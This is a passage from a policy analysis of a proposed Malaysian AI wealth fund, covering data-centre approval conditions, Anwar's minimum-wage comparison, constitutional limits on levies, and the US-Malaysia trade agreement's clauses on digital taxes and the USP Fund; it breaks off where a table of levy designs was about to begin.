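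The gains from Malaysian firms using AI are harder to measure, because they appear as lower costs, higher profits or better products in every industry. A clinic that uses AI to save staff time, or a bank that uses it to catch more fraud, doesn't report the gain as separate AI income. In December 2026 the economy minister was still urging more local firms, especially small ones, to adopt AI, which suggests that most of this benefit is still to come. Ordinary company tax would collect some of it, but a charge on data centres would not.

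### Is Malaysia an AI landlord?

Kua Kia Soong, a writer and former MP, used the phrase "AI landlord" in his November article for Aliran, a civil-society group, to express the worry that Malaysia supplies land, power and water while foreign companies own the technology. He argued that countries advance by building their own expertise, research and intellectual property. The Star's *IPI and the data centre effect* (2026) argued that data centres create few jobs for the money invested and that the same sum might employ more people in chip factories.

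The government argues that the number of jobs is a poor measure of data centres' value. MIDA's chairman, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, compared the centres to the country's main highway and said "you cannot judge its value by the number of toll operators" (The Star's *Data centres generate wider indirect economic spillover benefits*, 2026). MITI says they attract makers of servers, chips and cooling systems and train local workers (MIDA's *MITI*). Officials have also started matching suppliers with operators, and in September 2026 MIDA introduced 51 Malaysian vendors to 14 data-centre companies.

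The critics are right that data centres create few direct jobs. The RM144.4 billion of data-centre projects with tax incentives should create 1,429 jobs, or one for every RM101 million. Across all industries, the RM218 billion of investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026 is expected to create 99,030 jobs, or one for every RM2.2 million, according to Business Today's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026). The data-centre jobs are good ones, though, with more than half paying over RM5,000 a month (The Exchange Asia's *Data Centre Investments Reach RM144.4 Billion By March 2025*).

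The highway comparison is partly fair. A highway is worth more than its tolls because Malaysian drivers and businesses use it. A data centre that trains a model for an American company, or serves customers in Singapore, does much less for Malaysian businesses, which could often buy the same AI service over the internet if the centre were in another country. The wider benefit depends on local firms supplying the centres and using their computing power. So far, the government's evidence of this consists mostly of forecasts and introductions.

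It is therefore reasonable to call Malaysia a "landlord" for now, although it earns more from data centres than the critics tend to acknowledge. AMRO's 70% estimate means a working data centre brings in significant local income every year. AMRO also points to Ireland and Singapore, where local participation in software and business services raised the value that data centres added. Malaysia could follow them, but it would need more skilled workers, and many of its graduates leave for better pay in Singapore.

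### Is AI widening inequality?

Anwar justified the fund by saying that AI can deepen inequality. That is plausible, but there is little evidence that it has already happened in Malaysia. In official household surveys, income inequality fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, when data-centre construction was already growing quickly. Employees received 33.5% of the technology sector's income in 2024, close to their share in the economy as a whole, so this figure doesn't suggest that AI reduced their share.

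The case for concern is about AI's possible future effects. In 2024 the government agency TalentCorp estimated that AI, digital technology and the shift to a greener economy would strongly affect about 620,000 jobs within three to five years, or 18% of jobs in ten major sectors. The estimate doesn't separate AI from the other two causes, and "affect" can mean a changed job as well as a lost one. AMRO (2026) lists stagnant wages and skills gaps among Malaysia's long-standing problems, and AI could worsen both if it mainly rewards people who are already well trained. The finance ministry raised a related concern a year before Anwar's interview, in a feature on bridging Malaysia's "Artificial Intelligence Divide" in its *Macroeconomic Outlook* (2025).

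Household surveys would also miss the gap that matters most for this fund, which is between Malaysians and the shareholders in other countries who receive much of the profit from AI. The surveys measure inequality only among Malaysians, so their results would not change if those shareholders became much richer while Malaysian incomes stayed the same.

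## What conditions does Malaysia already set for foreign AI and data-centre investors?

Foreign investors in Malaysia must pay the minimum wage. Ministers say they approve a data centre only if it brings AI or other advanced technology and the country has enough power and water for it. Some companies must hire or train Malaysians in return for tax breaks. No published condition appears to require companies to pay cash to citizens, although data centres pay a small compulsory charge into a public fund for renewable energy.

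### The condition in the interview

On *Dialog Negara*, Anwar gave the minimum wage as his example of firm conditions for investors. In Free Malaysia Today's Malay report, he calls it a *syarat*, or condition, that multinational companies must also meet. The minimum wage is a law that applies to both Malaysian and foreign employers. The rate has been RM1,700 a month since 2025, and a court can fine an employer up to RM10,000 for each underpaid worker.

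The minimum wage adds very little to a data centre's costs, because most jobs in the projects with tax incentives pay well above it. It is therefore a good example of the state standing firm against foreign companies, though it tells us little about what Malaysia requires of AI investors in particular. The other conditions below come from legislation and ministers' statements on other occasions, so Anwar may not have had them in mind that evening.

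### Who approves a data centre

Malaysia has no single licence for data centres. The trade ministry, MITI, licenses factories, but a data centre counts as a service and doesn't need a manufacturing licence. To build one in Johor, a company needs land, planning permission, electricity and water, and a different body controls each.

The state government controls land. To build on farmland, a company must ask the state to change the land's permitted use and pay a one-off premium. The state can write conditions into the land title, and the National Land Code lets it fine an owner who breaks them or take the land back. The local council decides on planning permission. Building without it is a crime under the Town and Country Planning Act 1976, punishable by a fine of up to RM500,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

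A data-centre investor signs an electricity supply agreement with TNB, which the Energy Commission regulates, and gets water from a state water company licensed by SPAN, the federal water regulator. The federal Data Centre Task Force, led by the trade and digital ministries, reviews projects. MIDA and the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation handle tax incentives and can ask for commitments in return.

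Any of the bodies that control land, power or water can stop a project by refusing its application. A refusal from TNB is probably the hardest to get round, since few sites could generate 100 megawatts of their own. But these bodies have much more bargaining power before construction than after it. Cutting off a working data centre would interrupt its customers' services and frighten other investors, so officials would be reluctant to do it over a broken promise about training.

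Johor offers the clearest evidence that officials turn projects away. In June 2024, the state set up a committee to vet data centres, and by November it had rejected nearly 30% of applications. A year later, Johor stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres because of their water use. The tiers rate how well a data centre keeps running when equipment fails, with Tier 4 the most reliable, so refusing the lower tiers was at best an indirect way to save water.

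### The limit on data centres without AI

On 24 February 2026, Anwar told the lower house of Parliament that the government had restricted new data centres unrelated to AI for nearly two years, to reduce pressure on the power grid and water supply. According to Bernama's *Non-AI data centres restricted, power and water supply sufficient* (2026), he said that projects with benefits for AI or high technology won approval more easily, and that the government had already stopped all new applications unrelated to them. *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns* (Luqman Amin, 2026) quotes him describing the unwanted projects as "merely data centres taking advantage of cheaper water facilities and lower energy prices".

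The industry seems to have had little notice of this policy. w.media's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers* (2026), a trade report, called the answer a surprise, which suggests that the government had not published a rule two years earlier. Reports also differ on the policy's scope. Bernama reported that it covered data centres that had "nothing to do with AI". The Star's *‘Nod only for data centres that benefit us’* (2026) quoted Anwar as saying that the government had limited data centres generally, "especially those unrelated to AI". The Star's version would let officials turn down AI projects too.

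It is also unclear what counts as an AI data centre. Luqman Amin distinguishes centres designed for complex AI work from those for general computing, but one building can do both, and its owner can change the servers after approval. Officials would need a test they could repeat once the centre was running. The definition in Sanders' bill is one example.

The limit does not fit its stated purpose very well. Anwar said in the same answer that AI data centres need a great deal of power and water, particularly for cooling. A rule that admits them and excludes ordinary ones may reduce the number of data centres while favouring the heaviest users. The limit makes more sense as a way to save scarce power for projects that might bring skills and technology.

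In his reported answer, Anwar did not say how many applications had been stopped or name any company. Malaysia still approved 33 data-centre and cloud projects in the first quarter of 2026, so there was clearly no general freeze. Those projects may all have met the AI test, so their approval doesn't prove that the limit had no effect.

### Enough power for everyone else

In July, MITI said the government would approve a data centre only after making sure that the country had enough energy and water for its people and local industries, according to The Star's *Government to approve data centre projects* (2026).

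That promise depends on the forecast behind it. In February, Anwar cited energy ministry projections, based on current applications, that capacity would be adequate for the next one to two years. A data centre takes about that long to build, so a project approved that month might open just as the forecast ended and then run for decades. For the longer term, Anwar pointed to power lines from Vietnam and hydropower from Sarawak, a Malaysian state on Borneo. Both could help, but neither currently provides spare power to Johor.

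The limit set by the test can also rise, because the government and TNB are adding capacity. At an energy conference in June, TNB's chairman said the company was expanding grid connections for data centres with additional government allocations. The energy minister put the government's commitment to the energy transition at RM43 billion, only part of which concerns data centres, according to Xinhua's *Energy transition can be accelerated through AI* (2026). Malaysian taxpayers and electricity customers could pay for some of the new grid if the data centres' bills don't cover its cost.

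Electricity tariffs are meant to prevent this. The schedule that took effect in July 2025 charges businesses by the voltage at which they connect and set the average base tariff at about 45 sen per kilowatt-hour. Analysts expected large data centres' bills to rise roughly 10% to 15%. The tariff has legal force, and TNB can disconnect a customer who doesn't pay. In December, Anwar discussed higher rates for very profitable companies, but these are still under consideration.

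If the government did adopt them, households might benefit without receiving any money. A regulated power company can collect only a set total from its customers, so when data centres pay more, other customers' bills can be lower. This would share the gains, but people would have trouble noticing it, and households that use more electricity would get more help.

### Water rules

Data centres in Peninsular Malaysia have paid their own water tariff of just over RM5 per 1,000 litres since August 2025. The tariff raises little extra income. If it were RM2 above the ordinary rate, the 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example would pay about RM3 million more a year.

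Refusing to supply water has a much larger effect than charging for it. SPAN's chairman has said that data centres in Johor, Selangor and Negeri Sembilan applied for 808 million litres a day, but the authorities could provide only 142 million. Operators can reduce their demand by using treated wastewater or cooling systems that recirculate water, and Johor officials have pressed them to do so. But some of these cooling systems need more electricity, so a strict water condition can make the power problem worse.

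### Environmental conditions

On 4 November, the day Google announced its US$15 billion investment, Anwar said that strict environmental conditions were in place to address concerns about data centres (The Star, *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Anwar*, 2026). The terms officials set for individual projects are not generally public, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict those terms are, though some general rules are easier to examine.

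The Energy Efficiency and Conservation Act 2024 applies to any business that uses at least 21,600 gigajoules of energy a year. The example data centre uses about 2.2 million gigajoules, roughly a hundred times the threshold. Its owner must appoint a registered energy manager, run an energy management system and arrange regular audits, but the Act doesn't cap consumption. Fines reach roughly RM100,000, about what this data centre would spend on electricity in three hours.

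MITI has also issued a guideline on sustainable data centres. One of its measures is power usage effectiveness, the total energy a site uses divided by the energy that reaches the computers. A score of 1.4 means that for every 100 units that power the computers, another 40 go to cooling, lighting and other needs. A company that misses a guideline's target commits no offence, but it could lose its tax incentive if the incentive's terms include the target.

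An efficient data centre can still use a lot of energy. A company that improves its efficiency score from 1.4 to 1.2 but doubles its number of computers will use about 70% more electricity. The limit on total supply therefore matters more for the grid than the efficiency score.

### Jobs, suppliers and computing power

According to Zakkina Wati Ahmad Tarmizi (2026), in *Malaysia perketat penilaian pelaburan AI* ("Malaysia tightens assessment of AI investments"), officials said in June that the country would continue to ensure that every AI investment brought positive economic spillovers from the first day of its implementation. Taken literally, this standard is odd for data centres, because on the first day there is only a building site and the benefits go mostly to construction firms. Local software companies and users would benefit later, if at all.

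The firmest local-benefit conditions are the hiring and green-technology commitments attached to the DESAC tax incentive. A company that fails to meet them risks losing the incentive. But most approved data centres don't have the incentive, so they have no such commitments unless officials obtained them in some other way.

Alongside its conditions, Malaysia guarantees some freedoms to companies with Malaysia Digital status, which the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation administers. These include the right to hire foreign specialists and freedom of ownership, so a foreign owner doesn't need a Malaysian partner. The ownership guarantee helps to attract companies, but it also means that the public has no automatic share in their profits.

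The government has relied more on introducing suppliers to data-centre companies than on imposing obligations. Training works similarly, and there is no public sign that Google would face a penalty for training fewer Malaysians than it promised. Google's spending on shared waterworks in Negeri Sembilan is more tangible, but equals only about 1% of its planned investment. This benefit was negotiated and there is no standard rate, so another company might agree to more or to nothing.

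No published national rule appears to reserve computing capacity for Malaysians. This is a notable gap because computing power is the benefit these investors are best placed to provide. A university or small firm could use a reserved share of a data centre's AI chips even if the profits went abroad. The owner would probably object to losing the rental income from those chips, but the same objection applies to any condition that costs investors money.

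### AI companies without a data centre

Most of these conditions don't apply to a company that sells AI subscriptions to Malaysians from abroad, because it needs no land, power or water in Malaysia, but the planned AI Governance Bill might. In February, Anwar said the bill would cover both developers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them, and would deal with accountability, risk and incident reporting. Bernama reported that the Digital Ministry was then at an early stage of drafting the bill, and that a special parliamentary committee was due to review it.

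Anwar also said that the Copyright Act 1987 already protected the material companies use to train AI, and that the Act needed better enforcement. Luqman Amin reported that the bill should ensure "economic fairness for AI creators". If this led to payments, they would go to authors, artists and other rights holders, a narrower group than the citizens an AI wealth fund would serve.

### How binding the conditions are

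The table separates laws from incentive terms and ministerial statements. A dash means no case involving a data centre appears in the public record.

| Condition | Form | Result of a breach | Evidence of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the minimum wage | Law | Fine for each underpaid worker | – |
| Obtain land and planning permission | Law, with state and council decisions | Fine, prison or loss of the land | Johor rejected nearly 30% of applications in 2024 |
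| Manage and audit energy use | Law | Fine | – |
| Meet the efficiency guideline | Published guideline | Possible loss of a tax break | – |
| Bring AI or advanced technology | Ministerial statement | Officials stop the application | Anwar says they have done so, without figures |
| Leave enough power and water for others | Ministerial statement, backed by control of supply | No approval or no connection | Water authorities could meet under a fifth of requests in three states |
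| Hire locally and use green technology | Terms of a tax incentive | Possible loss of the tax break | – |
| Bring benefits from the first day | Policy statement | Unclear | – |

Evidence of enforcement is strongest for decisions made before construction, when officials need only refuse approval. There is much less public evidence of what the state does when an approved company fails to meet its commitments. An AI wealth fund would depend on enforcement after approval, because companies would have to pay into it every year.

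A ministerial statement can still be effective, since a company that needs a grid connection has good reason to take a minister seriously. But a new government could drop the AI test without asking Parliament, and a rejected company would have little published text to base a complaint on.

### Payments that already go to the public

Data centres already pay the state taxes and land premiums. The minimum wage directs money to individuals, but only to the company's employees. None of this is a citizen dividend, and most of it applies to any large business.

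The closest existing payment is a 1.6% charge on businesses' electricity bills, which goes to the Renewable Energy Fund to support producers of renewable power. The example data centre, with a yearly bill of RM276 million, would pay about RM4.4 million, or 15 sen per citizen. The USP Fund is also financed by compulsory charges. Malaysia therefore already collects such charges for public funds, including from foreign-owned data centres, but it spends the proceeds on services and infrastructure.

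The approval system gives away something valuable, which is access to cheap water and energy. Anwar said that some applicants wanted only this, but approved companies receive it too. If the price is below what they would be willing to pay, permission to connect is worth money, and the company keeps the difference. A higher charge would let the public keep some of it. The government could keep its AI and local-benefit tests and charge the companies that pass them, which would address the usual objection that selecting by price favours the companies with the most money over those that would do the most for Malaysia.

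## Does the minimum-wage comparison hold, and what can be done before a law is passed?

The minimum wage is fairly good evidence that Malaysia can ask more of foreign companies without driving them away. It is much weaker evidence that they would pay into an AI wealth fund, because the minimum wage costs a data centre almost nothing and is backed by an Act of Parliament. Without a new Act, the government could negotiate payments or accept gifts, but it could impose a compulsory charge only if an existing Act allowed it.

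### Anwar's argument

Anwar said on *Dialog Negara* that multinationals had objected to the minimum wage because low wages had brought them to Malaysia. According to Free Malaysia Today, he replied that this "may have been true 30 years ago", but that companies now had to accept a higher standard of living. He didn't spell out the parallel with AI, but presumably it is that companies will also object to sharing their AI gains, and will also stay.

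He was right about cheap labour. Most Malaysian employers had relied heavily on low-skilled foreign workers since the 1990s because they cost so little, according to *Estimating the foreign workers' effect of minimum wage in Malaysian manufacturing sector* (Sheikh Ahmad Tajuddin, Abu Hasan and colleagues, 2021). One aim of the minimum wage was to reduce the number of these workers, so the government wanted some low-wage businesses to change and could tolerate losing a few, whereas it presumably doesn't want to lose data centres.

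### From RM900 to RM2,000

The National Wages Consultative Council Act 2011 created a council of employers, unions, officials and independent members to recommend a minimum wage. A minister sets the rate by order, so Parliament doesn't have to pass a new Act for each increase. The first rate took effect in January 2013 for employers with at least six workers and covered all employers by January 2014, according to *The Impact of Minimum Wage Implementation on Women's Earnings* (Cheah, 2019).

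| Starting date | Monthly minimum wage |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | RM900 in Peninsular Malaysia, RM800 in Sabah, Sarawak and Labuan |
| July 2016 | RM1,000 and RM920 |
| January 2019 | RM1,100 nationwide |
| February 2020 | RM1,200 in cities and larger towns, RM1,100 elsewhere |
| May 2022 | RM1,500 |
| February 2025 | RM1,700 |
| June 2027 (planned) | RM2,000 |

The minimum wage took effect less smoothly than Anwar's account suggests. Many small and low-profit firms asked for exemptions, and many migrant workers did not get the new wage until 2014. In early 2013 the cabinet also let employers deduct the government's levy on migrant workers from those workers' pay, which moved part of the cost back onto some of the country's lowest-paid people. An AI levy could have a similar problem if data-centre owners passed it on to Malaysian customers.

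Employers have since become more relaxed. Anwar announced the RM2,000 rate in his budget speech on 9 October 2026, and more than four million workers should benefit, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Lebih 4 juta pekerja nikmati gaji minimum RM2,000 bermula Jun 2027* (2026). In The Star's *MEF backs minimum wage hike* (2026), the president of the Malaysian Employers Federation called the June 2027 start "a sensible step" that gave businesses time to plan. Salvador (2026) reported in *Malaysia plans RM2,000 minimum wage with relief for smaller firms* that the manufacturers' federation also welcomed the increase but wanted clear rules on exemptions.

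The same budget proposed a starting salary of RM2,500 for graduates and semi-skilled workers. According to The Star's *Bosses* (2026), employers want this to remain a guideline and warn that a compulsory rate could raise costs and affect hiring. They seem willing to accept a compulsory increase if they know the amount and have eight months to prepare, but they have no figure or date for the AI wealth fund.

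### What happened to jobs and investment

Studies have reached different conclusions about how the minimum wage affects jobs in Malaysia. Research on the 2016 increase found no significant fall in employers' demand for labour, while a review written after the 25% rise in 2022 predicted job losses and more employers breaking the law. Unemployment fell from 3.9% in May 2022 to 3.3% at the end of 2023, but the economy was recovering from the pandemic and would probably have added jobs anyway. National figures can also hide losses among low-skilled workers, whom a minimum wage affects most.

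Foreign direct investment rose from about US$9 billion in 2012 to US$12 billion in 2013, the minimum wage's first year, and remained around US$10 billion or more in each of the next three years. Investment was RM66 billion (about US$16 billion) in 2025, when the minimum wage rose to RM1,700. These figures don't prove that the minimum wage was harmless, since investment might have grown faster without it, but any loss was too small to stand out.

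Malaysia's Ministry of Finance also reported that inflation had fallen to 1.1% in June 2025 and that reforms, including the minimum-wage increases, had not unduly affected it. The ministry's *Pre Budget Statement 2027* (2026) reports that Malaysia rose to 15th in the 2026 IMD World Competitiveness Ranking, its best result since 2015. The ministry attributes the rise to more efficient government and business and better infrastructure, so the ranking is useful mainly as evidence that higher wages need not make a country less competitive.

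Small Malaysian firms have probably found the minimum wage harder to pay than multinationals have. The government will exempt small and medium-sized firms with annual sales below RM50 million from the 2027 increase. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said the exemption would apply for now because some of these firms were still under pressure (The Star's *Budget 2027* (2026)). If multinationals could afford the minimum wage fairly easily, their compliance is weak evidence of how they would respond to a charge that was harder to afford.

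### Why a data centre is different

Even if all 50 permanent staff at the example data centre earned the minimum wage, the RM300 increase would cost only RM180,000 a year. A levy of 1% on the subsidiary's revenue of RM1.05 billion would cost RM10.5 million, nearly 60 times as much and about a fifth of its profit. An owner who readily accepted the wage increase could therefore still oppose the levy.

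The comparison works better for an electronics factory. One with 5,000 workers on the minimum wage would pay an extra RM18 million a year, enough to make its owner consider moving to Vietnam or Indonesia. The factories that stayed through earlier increases are therefore the best support for Anwar's argument, but they are not the companies an AI wealth fund would be most likely to charge.

A minimum wage also pays people for work they do for a company, whereas most recipients of a citizen dividend would have no connection with the companies funding it. Supporters of a levy would have to rely instead on the argument about land, power and water. That argument is a better justification for charging each data centre for what it uses than for a levy on AI profits in general.

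Malaysian employers must pay the minimum wage too, although the exemption for smaller firms means the 2027 increase will fall mostly on larger companies. A levy could likewise apply to every data centre above a certain size, whoever owns it. A charge on foreign companies alone would be harder to justify by comparison with the minimum wage, and might conflict with Malaysia's trade commitments.

### Bargaining before and after construction

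A company can choose another country before it builds a data centre, but leaving afterwards is expensive. Suppose building in Johor rather than Indonesia would save a company RM30 million a year. Before construction, any extra annual charge above that amount would make Indonesia cheaper.

Now suppose the company has already built in Johor, and moving would cost RM1.5 billion for a new building and grid connection. Spread over 15 years and ignoring interest, that is RM100 million a year. Moving would then make financial sense only if the charge exceeded about RM130 million. The economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for this shift in power, in which a foreign investor gets good terms while the host country is trying to attract it, then loses bargaining power once it has spent money it can't recover.

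The shift is smaller for a data centre than for an oil field. Much of the money goes into servers, which the owner can ship abroad and will probably replace after about five years, when it could put the new ones somewhere else. The company may also be planning more sites. If Malaysia raised the charge as soon as the first one opened, the company could cancel the second, and its competitors would notice.

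Still, other places can't easily copy Johor's location next to Singapore, which has little land and limits new data centres. Sites with large grid connections are also scarce. Both give Malaysia some bargaining power even before construction, though how much depends on what Indonesia and Thailand offer.

The best time to set terms is therefore before a company builds, when it can still include the charge in its plans. At the end of 2025, at least two-thirds of the capacity that AMRO projected for 2029 did not yet exist, which is a strong reason to begin talks before a law is ready. Every project that the government approves without a payment clause will be harder to charge later, particularly if its owner has been promised stable terms.

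### What the constitution requires

The government can't turn those talks into a tax by itself. Article 96 of the Federal Constitution, which *Part VII Financial Provisions* (2021) reproduces, forbids any federal tax "except by or under the authority of federal law". Because of the words "or under", Parliament can pass an Act that creates a levy and lets a minister set the rate by order, much as the minimum-wage Act does for pay.

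Under Article 97, money that the federal government raises or receives, including gifts, goes into the Federal Consolidated Fund, its main account, unless the constitution or a federal law provides otherwise. The Financial Procedure Act 1957 lets the finance ministry keep separate trust accounts within the Consolidated Fund, so the government could set AI money aside without a new Act. A fund with its own board and lasting protection from a future finance minister would need a stronger legal basis.

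Article 13, the property clause, is less of an obstacle to a levy than to a compulsory transfer of shares. A moderate levy would probably not count as an acquisition, since every tax takes money without compensation, but a very heavy charge on a few named companies might.

The federal government and the states also share control of the resources that data centres need. The federal government controls electricity in Peninsular Malaysia and most taxes, while the states control land. Since 2005, both have been able to make laws on water supply in the peninsula, but rivers remain mainly a state matter. Money that a state raises goes into its own consolidated fund, so a land premium from a data centre in Johor belongs to Johor. The federal government would need Johor's agreement to put any of it into the AI wealth fund, and Johor might reasonably ask why people in other states should share the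 money when its own residents live with the construction and the pressure on water.

### What "engaging now" could mean

Anwar did not explain what he meant by engaging with companies before a law exists, but he had recently taken a similar approach to pay. In September 2026, the government said it would look for ways to make highly profitable companies raise low wages, including by negotiating with them (Samsu Hadi, 2026, *Syarikat untung tinggi masih bayar gaji rendah, PM mahu tindakan lebih tegas*). Thirteen days later, Anwar announced the higher minimum wage. If he treats AI the same way, talks would be a first step towards a compulsory rule.

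The government has several legal options.

| Option | Does it need a new Act? | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contribution | No | Nothing happens |
| Negotiated payment for a new project | No, if officials already have the power to offer what the company gets in return | It may lose a tax break or a land deal |
| Licence condition | Not if the licensing law already allows such a payment | The regulator can penalise it |
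| Higher rate of an existing tax | Not if the tax law lets a minister set the rate | It faces the usual tax penalties |
| New levy | Yes | It faces the penalties in the new Act |

Voluntary contributions would be the quickest to arrange but the least reliable. In 2018 the government asked the public to help reduce the national debt by donating to a fund called Tabung Harapan Malaysia. It collected about RM200 million in under eight months, or about RM7 per citizen, though it was never meant to provide a yearly income. Companies might give more in return for good publicity, but they could stop whenever profits fell.

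Pressure works better on companies that the state already owns or influences. The finance ministry's *Kenyataan Pra Belanjawan 2026* lists 34 state-linked investors and companies that committed to pay 153,000 workers at least RM3,100 a month, over 80% more than the legal minimum. The government can't expect Google or Microsoft to comply as readily.

Negotiated terms are more promising. The government could offer a tax incentive to a new data centre on condition that its owner pays a set amount into a fund each year. If the owner signed a contract, the government could sue for missed payments, and the owner would know the cost before building. Google's shared waterworks also came out of negotiation.

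It would be safer for officials to offer companies an optional tax break in exchange for a payment than to sell them a permission they can't do without. After the First World War, Britain's Food Controller gave a dairy company permission to buy milk in south-west England on condition that it paid twopence a gallon. The company agreed but later refused to pay. In *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies*, the courts ruled that the payment was an illegal tax because Parliament had not authorised it. English cases don't bind Malaysian courts, but they can be persuasive, and Article 96 contains much the same principle. A company that agreed to pay only because officials would otherwise refuse planning permission might win back its money with a similar argument.

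Licence conditions have the same weakness if the payment has little to do with the purpose of the licence. Since 2022 many cloud providers have needed a class licence, a light form of registration, under the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. The communications ministry could examine whether the Act would support a contribution from them. The Act already supports the Universal Service Provision (USP) Fund, but that fund is for connectivity. Parliament would probably have to amend the Act to allow a citizen dividend.

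Existing taxes are the only realistic way to collect compulsory payments soon. The Service Tax Act 2018 lets the finance minister set the tax rate by order, and in March 2024 the government used that power to raise the rate on most taxable services from 6% to 8%. A similar change for computing services would need no new Act. But customers, including Malaysian firms that the government wants to use more AI, would bear much of the cost. The finance ministry would also have to join the study.

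A new levy would take longer. Parliament passed the minimum-wage Act in 2011, employers began paying the first rate in January 2013, and full coverage took another year. An AI levy would involve fewer companies and could be introduced faster, but even half that time would extend past National Day 2027.

Paying citizens is legally easier than charging companies. Parliament must authorise withdrawals from the Consolidated Fund, and it already does so each year for cash aid and similar help. The finance ministry says one programme, SARA for All, gives 22 million people RM100 each in assistance, or RM2.2 billion in total. The government could add an "AI dividend" to the next budget. But until companies paid more, the money would come from ordinary taxpayers or borrowing.

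## Would commitments to the United States block a charge on American companies?

A trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 would probably stop it from making American cloud companies pay directly into an AI wealth fund. The agreement does not seem to be in force, and it leaves more room for a charge on all data centres, regardless of ownership. At the end of 2026, the risk of retaliation is the larger obstacle, because the United States has proposed new tariffs on Malaysian goods and controls the supply of the most advanced AI chips.

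### The tax clause and the fund clause

Anwar and President Trump signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), usually called the ART, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. In return for better access to the Malaysian market, the United States would charge a 19% tariff on Malaysian goods instead of the 24% it had threatened, and would exempt 1,711 products, including palm oil and rubber. Malaysia also made promises about digital trade that limit how it can collect money from American companies, but not how it can spend that money, including on a citizen dividend.

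Under Article 3.1, the tax clause, Malaysia "shall not impose digital services taxes, or similar taxes, that discriminate" against US companies "in law or in fact". A digital services tax is usually a percentage of a company's revenue from online business, such as advertising. It discriminates in law if its text singles out American companies. It may discriminate in fact if its text is neutral but its design makes American companies pay. For example, if Malaysia charged 3% of cloud revenue above RM1 billion a year, and only three companies, all American, earned that much, then only American companies would pay the tax.

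The two governments have described this clause differently. A fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, reports a commitment to "refrain from imposing digital services taxes" and does not mention discrimination. The Malaysian trade ministry (MITI)'s *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says that Malaysia keeps full authority to tax digital services, and that foreign companies must still pay the existing service tax on them.

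The text supports MITI's position. So does the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents US technology companies and might have preferred the American version. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) concludes that such clauses "do not prohibit digital taxation outright". Article 3.1 does not require Malaysia to exempt American online services from the tax, which raised RM1.6 billion in 2024, although Wong (2025), in *Malaysia-US Trade Deal*, suggested when the deal was signed that Malaysians might soon get those services free of it.

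The fund clause is in an annex, which Article 7.6 makes an integral part of the agreement. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*, Malaysia agreed there to "remove a contribution requirement for US social media and cloud providers". As described, this promise isn't limited to discriminatory charges, so a levy that treated Malaysian and American cloud companies identically could satisfy Article 3.1 and still break the fund clause.

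### The Universal Service Provision Fund

The fund clause targeted the USP Fund, which takes 6% of phone companies' revenue to pay for rural phone towers and fibre. According to Wong, social media and cloud providers owed the same 6% as a condition of their licences, whether they were Malaysian or foreign. A cloud company with RM500 million of liable revenue would owe RM30 million a year even if it made a loss.

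Tengku Zafrul, then trade minister, confirmed which fund the government meant. The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal* reported that American social media and cloud companies would no longer have to pay the 6% charge. Wong asked whether Malaysian providers would get the same relief. If they don't, the clause will leave local companies paying a charge that their much larger American competitors don't have to pay.

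An AI wealth fund could easily resemble the USP Fund. Companies would pay a percentage of their revenue for operating in Malaysia, and the money would go into a separate public fund. Whether the clause covers it depends on what "domestic fund" means. The American fact sheet refers to "Malaysia's domestic fund", as though there were only one, which suggests the promise concerns only the USP Fund. Wong describes a promise about "a domestic fund", which could mean any such fund. The narrower reading fits the history better. But if Malaysia removed a 6% charge on American cloud companies and then introduced a similar one under another name, it would have trouble persuading Washington that it had kept its promise.

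Malaysia could instead put the levy into the government's main account and let Parliament vote money for the AI wealth fund separately, so that no company would be paying into a fund. Article 3.5 gives this approach some support. It bans customs duties on electronic transmissions but says the ban does not rule out internal taxes and fees, provided they follow World Trade Organization (WTO) rules against discrimination. Of the ten similar agreements that CCIA compared, only Malaysia's and Indonesia's include this clarification. American officials might still object if the law reserved the levy for the AI wealth fund, since the money would still end up there.

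### Is the agreement in force?

The US-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) is probably not in force. Under Article 7.2, it takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange written notices that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) reported on 23 June that the agreement was still unratified, and no later public statement appears to announce a change.

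Malaysia had lost much of its reason to ratify the deal quickly. The deal had lowered its tariff rate to 19%, but in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the underlying tariffs, and the United States could no longer collect them under that law. Trade between the two countries grew by 10.1% in the first four months of the year without a ratified agreement.

If the ART did take effect, Malaysia would have to keep both promises, but no court or tribunal would enforce them. Article 7.4 lets a government that suspects a breach review the terms and "take action in accordance with applicable domestic law", though the government should first seek consultations "when practicable". The United States would most likely respond to a breach with a tariff. Malaysia could request changes to the agreement, or leave it with 180 days' notice.

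The ART is signed but not ratified, so its detailed promises don't bind Malaysia. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty is still expected not to defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify it. One levy would hardly defeat the purpose of an agreement that also covers cheese names, shipbuilding and nuclear fuel. But it could damage the negotiations, because American officials would see it as a sign that Malaysia didn't intend to keep its other promises.

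If the two governments abandoned the ART, both clauses would no longer apply, but WTO rules still would. These generally forbid a country to treat one member's service companies worse than another's, so a charge on American cloud companies but not their Chinese rivals could still break them. The United States could also respond with tariffs without relying on the ART. Between 2019 and 2021, it investigated digital services taxes in France, the United Kingdom, India and several other countries, then announced retaliatory tariffs and suspended them.

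Ratification would not protect Malaysia from new tariffs either. In *The US–Malaysia Agreement*, the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent calls Article 7.4(1) a significant exception because it leaves both governments free to impose additional tariffs against what they consider unfair trade. The ART's legal status therefore matters less than it would for an ordinary trade treaty. The United States might retaliate against a levy that complied with the agreement, or overlook a breach if it had other priorities.

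### Four ways to charge

The table applies the two clauses to four possible designs, assuming that the ART is in force.
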